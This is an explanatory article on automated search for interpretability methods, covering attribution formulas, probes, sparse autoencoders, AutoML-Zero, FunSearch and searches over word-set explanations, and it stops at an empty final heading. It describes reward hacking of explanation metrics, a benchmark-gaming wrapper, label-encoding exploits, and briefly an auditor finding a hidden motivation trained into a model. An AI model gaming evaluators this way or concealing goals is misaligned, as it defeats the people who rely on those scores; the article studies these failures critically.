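# Automated discovery of interpretability methods: searching for new ways to explain neural networks

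## What it means to search for an interpretability method

Automated discovery of interpretability methods uses computer search to invent new procedures for explaining neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network do not decide how it turns an input into an output, and mostly do not know how it does so. Interpretability research tries to find this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

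An interpretability method is a repeatable procedure that takes a trained network, and often a particular input, and returns an explanation. The explanation might be a ranking of the input's features or a sentence about one internal component. Researchers have nearly always designed these methods by hand, but a few projects now automate part of the design.

### Attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders

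Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its influence on the network's output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put it formally: for an input with features x₁ to x_N and an output score S, an attribution is a list of N contributions, one per feature. A simple version multiplies each feature by the slope of the score in that direction:

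Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The slopes together form the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. Users typically lay these values over an image as a heatmap. In an example from *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a network classifies a photograph as a bedroom, and high values on the pixels of the bed suggest that the bed drove the decision.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

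p = sigmoid(w · h + c)

where the researcher fits w and c to labeled examples, and p estimates the probability that some property is present (that a prompt asks for something dangerous, say). Probes are cheap enough to run as monitors. They detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, so an accurate probe proves that h carries the information and leaves open whether the network uses it.

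A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W h + a),  ĥ = D f + d

and training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, the columns of D are the dictionary directions, and the second term pushes most entries of f to zero. Researchers use SAEs to split activations into candidate concepts without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. Somebody then still has to work out what each direction, or "feature", stands for.

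### Four activities that look alike

People have automated several different things in interpretability, and most of them are not the discovery of a method.

One kind of search uses a fixed method to find a better explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that improves the verbal description of a single SAE feature. The agent writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve matched prompts that should not, runs them all, scores the description on seven metrics and revises it. The initial description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting; the revised one was about informal French phrasing, which turned out to be the main trigger. Revised descriptions ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model.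 The French example is more persuasive than these percentages, because up to four revisions compete with each original, and if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent produces a better label for a feature but does not change the procedure for making labels.

Choosing among existing interpretability methods is different from searching for new ones. The AutoXAI system in *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) takes a user's data, model and preferences, filters a catalogue of explanation methods, and tunes the settings of each remaining one against an aggregate of evaluation scores. It can only return methods that were already in the catalogue.

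Training a network to describe another network's activations is a less clear case of searching for an interpretability method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and estimates the original activation as AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to minimize the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², so the verbalizer gets more reward when the reconstructor can recover h more accurately from its text. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

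That objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable because the team first trains both copies on ordinary summaries and uses a penalty to discourage drift. It does contain false claims, including quotations of phrases that never occurred in the prompt, but it is still useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a hidden motivation into a model. An automated auditor uncovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool, and in less than 3% without it.

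This is a borderline case of automated discovery. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, searched an enormous set of weights and found a mapping from activations to text that no person wrote. But people chose the recipe, including the two-part architecture, the objective and the training data, and another team would copy those choices to explain another model. The weights themselves work for only one layer of one model. Gradient descent also fits the weights of every probe and SAE within a design that people chose, and we don't credit it with inventing the probe. The same applies to the activation oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which learn from about a million examples to answer questions about activations. It therefore makes sense to say that a search discovers a method when it changes the recipe, but not when it only fits the recipe's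 parameters.

Generating a new procedure means changing the method's steps. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), for instance, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the program that defines a type of predictive model. Automatic tests score each version for accuracy and for how well a language model can read the result.

### The parts of a search

A search for an interpretability method needs a procedure space, which is the set of all methods the search can express and try. It also needs a generator that proposes the next candidate and an evaluator that automatically scores each one. Careful designers also set aside a held-out test, consisting of data, models or questions that they use only to check the search's result.

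The held-out test matters because picking the best of many scores favors candidates that got lucky. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined searches for programs that chain several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics. Each candidate's score was an average of only three runs over the problems. When the team ran the winners ten times on the same problems, the winners' accuracies dropped. On the test problems, every winner did worse than a simple, human-designed majority vote.

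Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a bound on this effect for programs that sort inputs into two classes. Suppose a search draws k programs, enough that one with error ε or less will probably turn up, and picks the program with the fewest mistakes on m validation examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the winner's true error is at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m)

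With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 6 percentage points. With 100 examples it is about 60, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also assumes that no candidate depends on the validation scores, and a search that builds on its own best results violates this assumption in every round. Any examples used to guide the search or choose its winner are therefore part of the evaluator, whatever a paper calls them, and the held-out test must use separate examples.

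Held-out data offer much less protection against reward hacking than against overfitting. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a common test of attribution methods alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and records how far the network's score falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and that the network's score may fall for that reason alone. A search could exploit this by favoring methods that pick the pixels whose alteration makes the image least like the training data. The winning method would do just as well on fresh images, because the flaw is in the test, so catching it requires a different kind of test.

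### A small procedure space

Attribution formulas form a procedure space small enough to work through by hand. In these formulas, g(x) is the gradient of the score at input x, and b is a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image. A program can subtract, multiply, take absolute values, and average the gradient over a set of inputs, either noisy copies of x or evenly spaced points on the straight line from b to x. Several well-known methods can be written as short programs using these operations.

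The right-hand column of the table applies each of them to an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a network with one input and the score S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Method | Program | Attribution at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | absolute value of g(x) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | x · g(x) | 0 |
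| SmoothGrad | average of g over noisy copies of x | about 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | (x − b) · average of g on the line from b to x | 1 |

The score differs by 1 between baseline and input, and there is only one feature, so its natural attribution is 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there, so multiplying it by the input also gives zero. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which gives 0.5, then multiplies by 2 to get 1. In general, its attributions add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced its method to remove visual speckle from heatmaps, not to solve the flatness problem. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, only about 2% of the noisy copies land where the function has any slope.

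The space also contains programs that are not in the table. One example averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input, a combination that Smilkov and colleagues had already designed by hand. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) presents another hand-designed method related to the two methods. A search that returned either program would have rediscovered a known method, and only a check of the literature would show this.

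The little language above cannot express some other methods, so no search within it can find them. DeepLIFT, for example, replaces the slope at every nonlinear step inside the network with an average slope, and the language has no instruction for changing how the gradient is computed. (Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT coincides with gradient times input if the network uses only ReLUs, has no additive constants and gets a zero baseline, but most networks do not meet these conditions.) Gideoni and colleagues saw the same limit in mathematics, on a problem where lower numbers are better. Searching within the usual formulation had improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every search method they tried reached 0.3482.

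A richer language makes the search space much larger, though. Suppose each instruction applies one of four operations to two operands, each read from one of five memory slots. That makes 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 possible instructions and 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible programs of ten instructions. A computer that tested a million programs a second would need about three million years to test them all. Many of these programs compute the same formula and most compute nothing of interest, so the total matters less than the share of good programs and how often a generator produces one.

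### What each generator gains and loses

A uniform sampler draws every program with equal probability. If a fraction p of the space is good, it needs about 1/p draws to find a good program. It doesn't learn from earlier draws, but it also isn't biased toward familiar programs and can't get stuck. It also provides an estimate of p, which is a useful baseline for judging more sophisticated generators. Uniform sampling is adequate if one program in ten thousand is good, but hopeless if only one in 10²⁰ is.

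A mutation rule copies a good candidate and changes a piece of it. AutoML-Zero uses this method to evolve learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. In the attribution example, a single edit, replacing g(x) with its average along the line, turns gradient times input into integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Mutation helps when candidates that are nearly right score better than those that are far off, because the search can then improve in small steps. Parity problems don't meet this condition. The task is to decide from examples whether a string has an even number of ones in certain positions, without knowing which positions, and a candidate that gets all but one of the positions right does no better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues compared several methods on these problems, including a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates. It scored between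 47% and 54%.

A language model writes code one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the probability it assigns to a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(program) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

Since the model learned those probabilities largely from text and code that people wrote, it is more likely to produce programs that resemble past human work than strange ones. The search shrinks from the whole space to 1/p draws, where p is now the chance that one draw from the model is good. On thirteen classification tasks, Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-5-Thinking 200 labeled examples and at most five attempts per task, and it found rules with perfect test accuracy on ten, including the parity problems. The model could run code while it worked, and without that ability it was perfect on only one task, so its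 success also depended on a good deal of trial and error within each draw.

The same results show the pull toward known work. The model recovered a textbook test for prime numbers and scored 100%. Accuracy fell to 81% when the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, a rule that is barely harder but that nobody writes down.

Prompts can reduce this bias somewhat. Ardeshir (2025), in *Towards Automated Machine Learning Research*, asked language models for new activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network. Prompts for a blend of standard functions gave valid code 98% of the time, and the resulting functions beat the standard ones in 5% of comparisons. Prompts for something unlike the standard functions gave valid code only 43% of the time, but the resulting functions won 52% of comparisons. The models were older, and the evaluator trained a tiny network for a single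 pass over small datasets, so the win rates may not carry over to anything larger. It still seems believable that asking for less standard functions produces a wider range of ideas but less valid code.

Generators can also be combined. In program search with a language model, the model rewrites code, an evaluator scores it, and good versions seed the next round. Researchers disagree about how much the seeding helps. Gideoni and colleagues took nine mathematical problems from work on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search system, and spent $20 per problem on each method. Independent draws from a language model matched or beat an elaborate evolutionary search on four of the nine problems. Draws with earlier working programs in the prompt, chosen with no preference for the better ones, did so on six. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports the opposite for its own tasks,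 where a simple climb from one program to a better one outperformed repeated sampling. These results can both be right, because a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of search strategies changes with the budget, and that on one task the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty.

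### Useful, valid, possible to evaluate

Whatever generator a search uses, a method it returns is useful if it helps someone predict, monitor or repair a network better than the hand-made alternative does with similar resources. A higher score on the search's own evaluator is weak evidence of that.

A method found by search is valid only if it works on data and models that the search never touched, and if its explanations depend on the network they are supposed to explain. Hand-made methods have also failed the second requirement. Gideoni and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that many image attribution methods produced maps much like those of an edge detector, whatever the model or the data.

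It is unclear whether an interpretability method can be evaluated at all. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye because there was no ground truth for a heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. A person who designs one method can argue for it on other grounds, but an automated search has only the score to guide it.

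## Evolving learning algorithms from basic operations

The main precedent for searching a nearly unrestricted space of procedures is *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project that searched for learning algorithms, not interpretability methods. A learning algorithm uses labeled examples to build a model that predicts the labels of new ones. *AutoML-Zero* is relevant here because it measured how rare good programs are in such a space and how much a simple evolutionary search improves on random sampling.

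Earlier attempts to automate machine learning mostly rearranged parts that experts had designed, such as ready-made network layers. Good solutions were so common among the possible arrangements that elaborate searches often did only slightly better than random ones. The expert-designed parts also biased the results toward existing designs, and Real and colleagues wanted to search without those parts.

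### Programs, memory and mutation

Every candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and puts starting values in memory. Predict reads an example's features and writes a prediction. Learn reads the correct label and can then change anything in memory, including the model's weights. The memory has numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), vectors (v0, v1) and matrices (m0, m1), all zero at the start.

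The evaluator places the features in v0 and the label in s0, and reads the prediction from s1. During training, it runs Predict and then Learn on each example. On the validation examples it runs only Predict, so the program has no access to those labels. A program's score is its median result across several tasks.

Each instruction applies one of 65 operations to the memory. The team chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as arithmetic, trigonometry, vector products, averages and random numbers. It left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to construct the gradient itself. One program from the middle of a run did so like this:

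| Function | Instructions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | v1 ← small random numbers; s2 ← −1.3 | Initializes the weights |
| Predict | s1 ← v0 · v1 | Computes a weighted sum of the features |
| Learn | s3 ← s1 / s2; s1 ← s0 + s3; v2 ← s1 × v0; v1 ← v1 + v2 | Computes an error and corrects the weights |

Put together, the program updates its weights by

w ← w + (y − p/1.3) · x

where x is the input, y the label, and p the prediction after the evaluator has squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. The textbook rule for this kind of model uses y − p. The search had assembled a nearly correct gradient out of arithmetic, with an odd division left in.

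The search starts from a population of empty programs, usually 100 to 1,000 per processor. In each cycle, it picks ten programs at random and copies the best one, a step known as tournament selection. It mutates the copy 90% of the time. It then adds the copy to the population and deletes the oldest program, however good that program is. A lineage therefore survives only if its copies keep winning tournaments, which should limit the influence of a single lucky score.

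A mutation can insert or delete a random instruction, fill one of the three functions with random instructions, or change one argument of an instruction. None of these rules refers to learning. Most mutations are useless, so the search needs to test programs very quickly. The team used small tasks and stopped poor programs early. They also ran each new program briefly, and if its first predictions matched those of an earlier program, they reused the earlier score. A single processor core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

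### How rare the good programs were

The team compared random and evolutionary search on very easy tasks. The program had to predict a number from eight features, and the true rule was either a weighted sum of the features (linear) or a weighted sum plus a constant (affine). A program was acceptable if it had a lower error than a hand-designed reference. In two of the four versions, the search had to find only the learning step.

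| Program to find | Acceptable programs in random search | Evolution's success rate relative to random search | Programs tested per success with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learning step only | 1 in 10⁶ | 2.9 times | 340,000 |
| Linear, whole algorithm | 1 in 10⁷ | 5.6 times | 1.8 million |
| Affine, learning step only | 1 in 10⁹ | 150 times | 6.7 million |
| Affine, whole algorithm | 1 in 10¹² | 23,000 times | 43 million |

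Real and colleagues report the rarity of acceptable programs and the relative success rates, and dividing one by the other gives the last column. From the easiest task to the hardest, the number of programs that random search must test to find an acceptable one grows a millionfold, while the number for evolution grows about 130-fold. At 10,000 programs a second on one core, random search would take about three years to find one affine algorithm, and evolution would take a little over an hour. The comparison understates evolution's advantage, because the team counted at most one success per run.

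Adding a single constant to the true rule made acceptable algorithms 100,000 times rarer. They are even rarer in the full search space than the table suggests, because the team allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. Without these restrictions, random search would have found nothing.

With nonlinear data, random search found nothing even under such restrictions. The labels came from a "teacher", a small two-layer network with random weights, so the team knew that a good program existed. When the evaluator used a single teacher, the evolved program contained that teacher's weights as constants. Memorizing the weights no longer worked with many teachers (up to 100, say), and evolutionary search then produced a two-layer network together with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients through layers.

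### Known techniques from empty programs

For its main experiments, the team lifted the restrictions, allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and ran 10,000 processes for five days. Each task was to tell apart two classes of tiny images, with each image compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. The team used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes to guide the search and the other 9 to choose a winner. It saved the test set of CIFAR-10, the main image collection, for the end.

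In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs the search had not used. The best program then reached 84.06% on full-size CIFAR-10 images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. It also beat the two-layer network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points on three other image datasets. The comparison looks fair, because the team used as much computing to tune the baselines as to discover and tune the evolved program. But the baselines were weak, and the program language could not express convolutions, the layers that much stronger image networks rely on.

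The winning program combined four known techniques. It added noise to its input, multiplied features with each other through a weight matrix, scaled each gradient to length one, and made its predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Summing the weights mattered most. Without it, validation accuracy fell by 4.11 points, compared with only 0.16 points without the noise.

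The team also started some searches from a working network and changed the task. When it cut the training data from 800 examples to 80, noise appeared inside the network in 8 of 30 runs and in none of the 30 control runs. When it shortened training, every run evolved a learning rate (the size of each correction) that shrank over time, but only 3 of 30 control runs did. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate to the sine of the absolute average of the weights. No control run did that, and Real and colleagues say they don't know why it happened.

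That odd learning rate is perhaps the closest the project came to something new. Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, called the work preliminary and wrote that they had yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms.

The results also depended on a lot of computing power. In a simplified version of the experiment, 53% of runs with 1,000 processes beat a plain neural network, compared with 10% of runs with 100 processes and none with ten.

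### Human choices and human cleanup

Real and colleagues admit that their search space still contains human bias. Programs process one example at a time, which rules out techniques that work on batches. Programs also have no loops or function calls, so a search has to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The space is arguably biased in other ways too, since its operations include a step function, which is the slope of ReLU, and its division into Setup, Predict and Learn already describes much of how supervised learning works.

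People also had to do a lot of work on the evolved programs. Some programs computed their learning rate from an unrelated quantity, such as the length of a vector, that happened to have a suitable value on the search tasks. On larger inputs, the value was wrong and accuracy collapsed. The team had to find these lines by reading the code and replace them with tunable constants.

Understanding why a program worked took longer. The team first used an automatic tool to remove instructions that had no effect on the prediction. It then looked for pieces of code that appeared in many independent runs, removed them to see whether accuracy fell, and added them to simpler programs to see whether accuracy rose. It tested six pieces of the winning program this way, and two had no measurable effect.

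### From random edits to language models

Random edits rarely make several coordinated changes at once, and over the next few years language models largely replaced random mutation as the source of edits. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a model trained on programmers' edits. It could repair a short function with five planted bugs in one step, while random mutation failed in all of 100,000 trials. Random mutation still had successes. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) started from AdamW, a standard rule for updating weights, and used mutation to find a simpler rule called Lion that often matched or beat it. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which repeatedly put two of its better programs in a prompt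 and had a language model write the next one. It improved on known results in open mathematical problems. *RecRSI* (2026) places AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in the same line of work, together with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) returned to AutoML-Zero's subject, learning algorithms, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete rules for learning from rewards, and banned the standard mechanisms during the search to push the models toward something unfamiliar.

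FunSearch also provides a direct measurement of what the language model adds. One of its tasks was to build a set of 3,003 vectors that satisfy certain constraints. People wrote the program that assembles the set, and the search evolved only the function that decides which vector to try next. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the language model found the complete set in two of five runs, within about 2.5 million programs. The random alternative used mutations similar to those behind Lion, and the team tuned them with the winning programs in view. It never got closer than 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. (That was still better than the team had expected, which suggests that the human-written frame did much of the work.)

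Sampling programs from the starting prompt, without feeding any back, never produced the full set either. This is stronger evidence for evolution than Gideoni and colleagues later found, perhaps because they used much stronger language models, which evolution may help less.

FunSearch's programs were easier to learn from than AutoML-Zero's. The researchers noticed that one program treated its coordinates symmetrically, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result. "When I study them, I learn something," Alexander Novikov, a member of the team, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

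However, *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) shows a language model's repeated edits settling into a cycle between two programs, whereas random mutation keeps adding new material. Evolved algorithms also still need human cleanup. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had to strip an evolved game-solving algorithm down to its core, and the simpler version did better on games not used in the search.

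### What carries over to explanations

AutoML-Zero's score is the hardest part to transfer to interpretability. People agree on what prediction accuracy means, and a computer can measure it in a fraction of a second, but they don't agree on what makes an explanation good. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best with an efficient evaluator, a score that registers partial improvement, and an isolated piece of code to evolve. A search for attribution methods could have all three and still end in reward hacking. This is less of a danger in mathematics, where the score is also the goal, as when the search is for the largest possible set of valid vectors and the score is the set's size.

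Fast testing may not transfer to interpretability either. Testing an explanation method can mean running a large network on many altered inputs, or training a new model. Sygkounas and colleagues trained every candidate 25 times, and one generation of their search took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. At that speed, testing the millions of blind guesses that AutoML-Zero relied on would take too long, so the generator has to propose better candidates.

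A search that tests explanation methods on a single network could build facts about that network into the method, just as the evolved program in the teacher experiment stored one teacher's weights. Testing the method on new images would not reveal this, because the network would be the same. The search therefore needs to use many networks, and the learning rates that failed on larger inputs suggest that the held-out test should include much larger networks.

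Finally, an evolved interpretability method may itself need explaining. An engineer can measure whether a learning rate equal to the sine of the average weight improves accuracy, and can use it without knowing why it works. If an attribution formula contained the same expression, its users would not know what its score for each pixel measured. Such a method could still be useful, as the verbalizer in the previous section helped an auditor uncover hidden motivations even though nobody fully understands that network. But that test had a known answer, and without one, users would have little reason to trust an opaque method.

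## Random and constrained search for feature attributions

Several teams have used existing evaluation scores to search for feature attributions. Some searched for the best explanation of a single prediction, and others for the best settings of a known method. Both kinds of search exposed weaknesses in the scores.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied which words of a text matter most to a classifier. They searched directly for the set of words with the best score, instead of computing a number for each word and keeping the words with the highest numbers, as one would with integrated gradients.

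### Scoring a set of words

Let p(x) be the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the full text x, and let E be the set of words that an explanation picks out. The team used two scores:

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone)

Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)

A good attribution has low Sufficiency, meaning the chosen words are enough to keep the model confident, and high Comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence without them.

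Suppose a model is 95% confident that the three-word review "dull lifeless film" is negative, and that its confidence changes as follows when words are missing:

| Chosen words | Confidence with only these | Sufficiency | Confidence without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| lifeless | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
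| dull, lifeless | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Either adjective alone is enough for the verdict, so each has good Sufficiency. Each also has poor Comprehensiveness, because removing one leaves the other in place. The pair scores well on both, and its Comprehensiveness is far more than the sum of the two adjectives' scores. Adding up scores for single words would therefore underestimate the pair's Comprehensiveness, which is a reason to test whole sets.

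Hase and colleagues averaged Sufficiency over sets with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and Comprehensiveness over removals of the same sizes. They could test every possible set only for very short texts. In one of their datasets the average document has 279 tokens, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose 14 (5%) of them.

### How random search fared

The simplest method tested was random search, which draws sets of words of the right size, scores each one and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search, the best of the new methods, starts from ten random sets. It swaps a chosen word for an unchosen one, keeps the change only if the score improves, and never tests the same set twice. The strongest of the existing methods tested was LIME, which hides random words in many copies of the text, fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions, and uses each word's weight as its importance.

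The team compared the methods on six text classification datasets, with ten copies of the language model BERT trained on each. The searches could run the model 1,000 times for each set size.

For short film-review snippets, testing every set also gave the true optimum. Parallel Local Search matched the best possible Sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best possible Comprehensiveness (on a scale where full confidence is 100). LIME trailed the search methods by 2.86 to 3.86 points. But this test was easy, because a ten-word text has at most 252 sets of any one size. A search that tries 1,000 sets without repeats is almost certain to find the best one. Random search also came within 0.3 points of the optimum.

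The other five datasets have longer texts. These are the results for normally trained models:

| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better): LIME / random / local search | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): LIME / random / local search |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 / −1.5 / −1.7 | 82.2 / 87.4 / 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 / −0.6 / −1.2 | 52.0 / 55.8 / 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 / −17.1 / −20.8 | 47.6 / 42.8 / 56.3 |
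| FEVER | −0.2 / −1.5 / −2.0 | 33.9 / 32.5 / 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 / −7.4 / −10.2 | 39.8 / 35.3 / 40.0 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. The team also trained a second set of models in a different way, described below, which makes 20 comparisons in all. Random search beat integrated gradients in all 20. It also beat two new methods from the same paper, winning all 20 comparisons against a search guided by gradient descent and 19 of 20 against a search that used gradients to predict which swap would help. Without the random baseline, these two methods might have seemed reasonably good. Against LIME, random search won nine of ten comparisons on Sufficiency but only three of ten on Comprehensiveness.

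Random search failed on most of AutoML-Zero's problems. It succeeds here probably because many different sets of words score nearly as well as the best one, so a thousand draws are enough to find one of them.

The main comparison gave the searches an advantage, because they used 1,000 model runs for each of four set sizes, while LIME produced one ranking with about 1,000 runs and used it for all four. The team therefore repeated the experiment with the searches limited to 250 runs per size. The searches still won 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME won 8, mostly on Comprehensiveness. Most of the searches' gains came within the first 250 runs, although Parallel Local Search was still improving after 1,000 on long documents.

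A more serious problem is that the searches optimized the same scores that the team used to rank the methods. LIME and integrated gradients were not designed to maximize either score. The results are therefore weak evidence that the winning sets are useful.

### Strange inputs

Blanking out 90% of a text's words may lower the score only because the input is unfamiliar, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues noted for altered images. Hase and colleagues don't accept this version of the objection. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words is unambiguously what changed the prediction.

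Hase and colleagues base their own objection on readers' expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data. But training data provide little information about how a model should respond to inputs unlike any it has seen, so its response depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Blanking out the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol. Every importance score then depends on the model's confidence for that symbol, and the model had no training examples from which to learn what that confidence should be.

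A search can exploit such accidents by keeping whichever input gets the most extreme response.

The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, trains the model on texts with missing words. Every training batch includes a second copy of each text with the same label, but with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens visible. This lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between several ways of hiding a word, such as deleting it or replacing it with a mask symbol.

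The explanation scores often became much worse after this training. With random search, Comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6, and Sufficiency on SNLI rose from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the scores too easy to optimize. Part of the fall in Comprehensiveness may have another cause, since a model trained on fragments should lose less confidence when words are removed. The SNLI result is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the searches had been finding fragments that made ordinary models confident without good reason.

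### Whether retraining is enough

Counterfactual Training is useful only to people who control how a model is trained. Someone who wants to explain an existing model would have to replace it with a different one.

Counterfactual Training also uses random fragments, while a search picks unusual ones. Hase and colleagues tried training on fragments chosen by real explanation methods, but this took a lot of computation, the fragments kept changing as the model learned, and the scores sometimes looked like those of ordinary models. Even with Counterfactual Training, the best fragments found by search on Evidence Inference had a Sufficiency of −20.3, so the model was about 20 points more confident with part of the document than with all of it. The search may have left out evidence for the other labels, or it may have found another quirk of the model, and the score doesn't show which.

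*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a later, similar form of training that does better than the earlier remedy at making masked texts familiar to the model. The training did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were normal inputs for the model.

But familiar inputs don't stop every exploit. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) first showed how easily someone can inflate an ordinary model's scores. They added a wrapper that detects whether a text is complete. It passes complete texts to the model unchanged, returns full confidence when given only the explanation, and returns zero confidence when the explanation is missing. On film reviews, this raised one method's Comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations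 for complete texts. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, better than any real method without it.

If the models were fixed, a search for attribution methods could not use this trick, because it would control only which words to highlight. Hsia and colleagues found another exploit that requires only that choice. It targets EVAL-X, which evaluates attributions using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, much as Hase and colleagues recommend for the classifier itself. Two simple schemes that encode the predicted label in the choice of words got optimal scores. A crude example of such encoding is to highlight a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The attack may not work directly on Counterfactual Training, which differs from EVAL-X, but it shows that training on random masks is not a general defense.

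An explanation can also score well without containing what it should. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from other researchers in which a model decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 has perfect Sufficiency because the model gives the same answer when it is given only that 8, yet there is evidence that the model counts all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues blame the objective rather than the search. That seems right, but an automated search has only the objective to guide it, so automating the search doesn't avoid the problem.

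*Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI* (Tjoa, Khok and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example for images. Its score adds a heatmap to the image and measures how much the network's output for the correct class rises relative to the others. In a simple linear case, using the image itself as the heatmap doubles the input and so doubles the correct class's lead, which raises the score without indicating which pixels matter. The team ruled out such heatmaps by hand before training heatmaps to maximize the score.

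### Tuning existing methods

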